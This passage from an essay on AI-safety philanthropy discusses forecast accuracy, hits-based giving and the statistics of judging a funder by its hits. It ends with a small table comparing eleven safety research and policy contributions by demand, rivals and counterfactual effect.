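where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored about 0.22, which is only a little better. Its staff had a good sense of how uncertain they were, but a limited ability to tell in advance which things would happen.

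The study acknowledged that the person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and that the forecasts scored so far might not be typical. Most of the forecasts were also about a grant's near-term results. A forecast that an institute will hire five researchers can come true even if the institute's work never changes anyone's decision.

An outside review of a smaller funder had similar limits. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere looked at 23 early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many newcomers to AI safety. He judged that six had gone better than expected, five about as expected, and six worse. He found too little information to judge the other six.

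Open Philanthropy never expected most of its grants to succeed. In a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*, Holden Karnofsky argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of a funder's impact, as they do for investors in start-ups. He was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. He also warned against insisting on strong evidence or expert agreement, because other funders may have rejected the best opportunities for lacking them.

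One of his examples was the contraceptive pill. The heiress Katharine McCormick funded its development almost alone. TRACES followed the pill back to research that had no practical aim. Both accounts can be right, because McCormick's money came after other research had made the pill possible. A funder looking for the next hit has to judge whether the necessary research has been done, as well as whether the idea is good.

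Hits-based giving makes it hard to tell from results whether a funder has good judgement. Suppose that a good funder's grants each have a 10% chance of being a hit, and a poor funder's have 5%. After 20 grants, the good funder has a 12% chance of no hits (0.9²⁰), against 36% for the poor one (0.95²⁰). Even one hit is weak evidence of good judgement, since the poor funder has a 64% chance of at least one. A funder can therefore repeat the same mistakes for a decade and blame bad luck, or learn the wrong lesson from one great success.

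### A small test

The table compares eleven contributions by what someone could have known near the start. A contribution had a "policy window" if governments were already looking for measures of that kind, and "rivals" if other people were offering the same idea or a close substitute. The last column is "yes" if, without the safety community, a substitute would have arrived at least two years later. These are rough judgements.

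| Contribution and approximate start | Commercial use | Policy window | Rivals | Uptake | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for language models, 2019 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probes for misuse, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits of models' internals, 2021 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of hacking ability, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests of autonomy and evading oversight, 2022 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
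| Safety frameworks, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Controls on chipmaking machines, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on AI chips, 2020 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute thresholds, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRI's mathematics, 2014 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 | No | No | No | No | No |

Contributions were taken up more often when there was demand for them. All seven that had a commercial use or a policy window found users, compared with two of the four that had neither. Those two were audits of models' internals and tests of autonomy, and both had backers inside or close to the companies that took them up.

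Influence over developers or governments, another plausible predictor, is a poor way to choose among these eleven contributions. All but MIRI's mathematics came from people who already held, or later got, posts with such influence. Christiano later took a senior post at the American AI Safety Institute, but his work on eliciting latent knowledge still found no users. Nobody knew in 2021 that he would get that job, so counting it as an early sign also relies on hindsight.

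Contributions without rivals more often had a large counterfactual effect. Among the nine contributions that found users, all four without rivals had a large effect, compared with one of the five with rivals. If the five large effects were assigned at random among the nine, all four contributions without rivals would get one about 4% of the time (5 of 126 combinations).

That result is fragile. Böhm's group, the main rival to OpenAI's work on RLHF in 2019, built only a summariser. If that doesn't count as a rival, the pattern becomes perfect and the chance of one at least this strong falls to 0.8%. But it is also reasonable to judge safety frameworks by the safeguards they produced. Without the frameworks, the most expensive of those safeguards might have come only a year later. By that measure frameworks no longer have a large effect, and the chance rises to 17%.

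The pattern is also partly circular, because the estimates of delay already depend on who else was working on each idea. The contributions aren't independent, since many of the same people worked on several of them. The decision to list hacking tests separately from autonomy tests came after it was clear that they had different histories.

The table's worst flaw is that it includes only two failures. The field has abandoned many more projects, most of which left little trace. Four of the table's six contributions without rivals had a large effect, which would be an excellent record for any funder, but adding ten failed projects without rivals would cut that rate to four in sixteen.

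A funder can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing people rather than specific contributions. Open Philanthropy's grant to launch CSET was partly a bet on Matheny. Open Philanthropy predicted influence well, but the grant gave it little say in how CSET's staff would use that influence.
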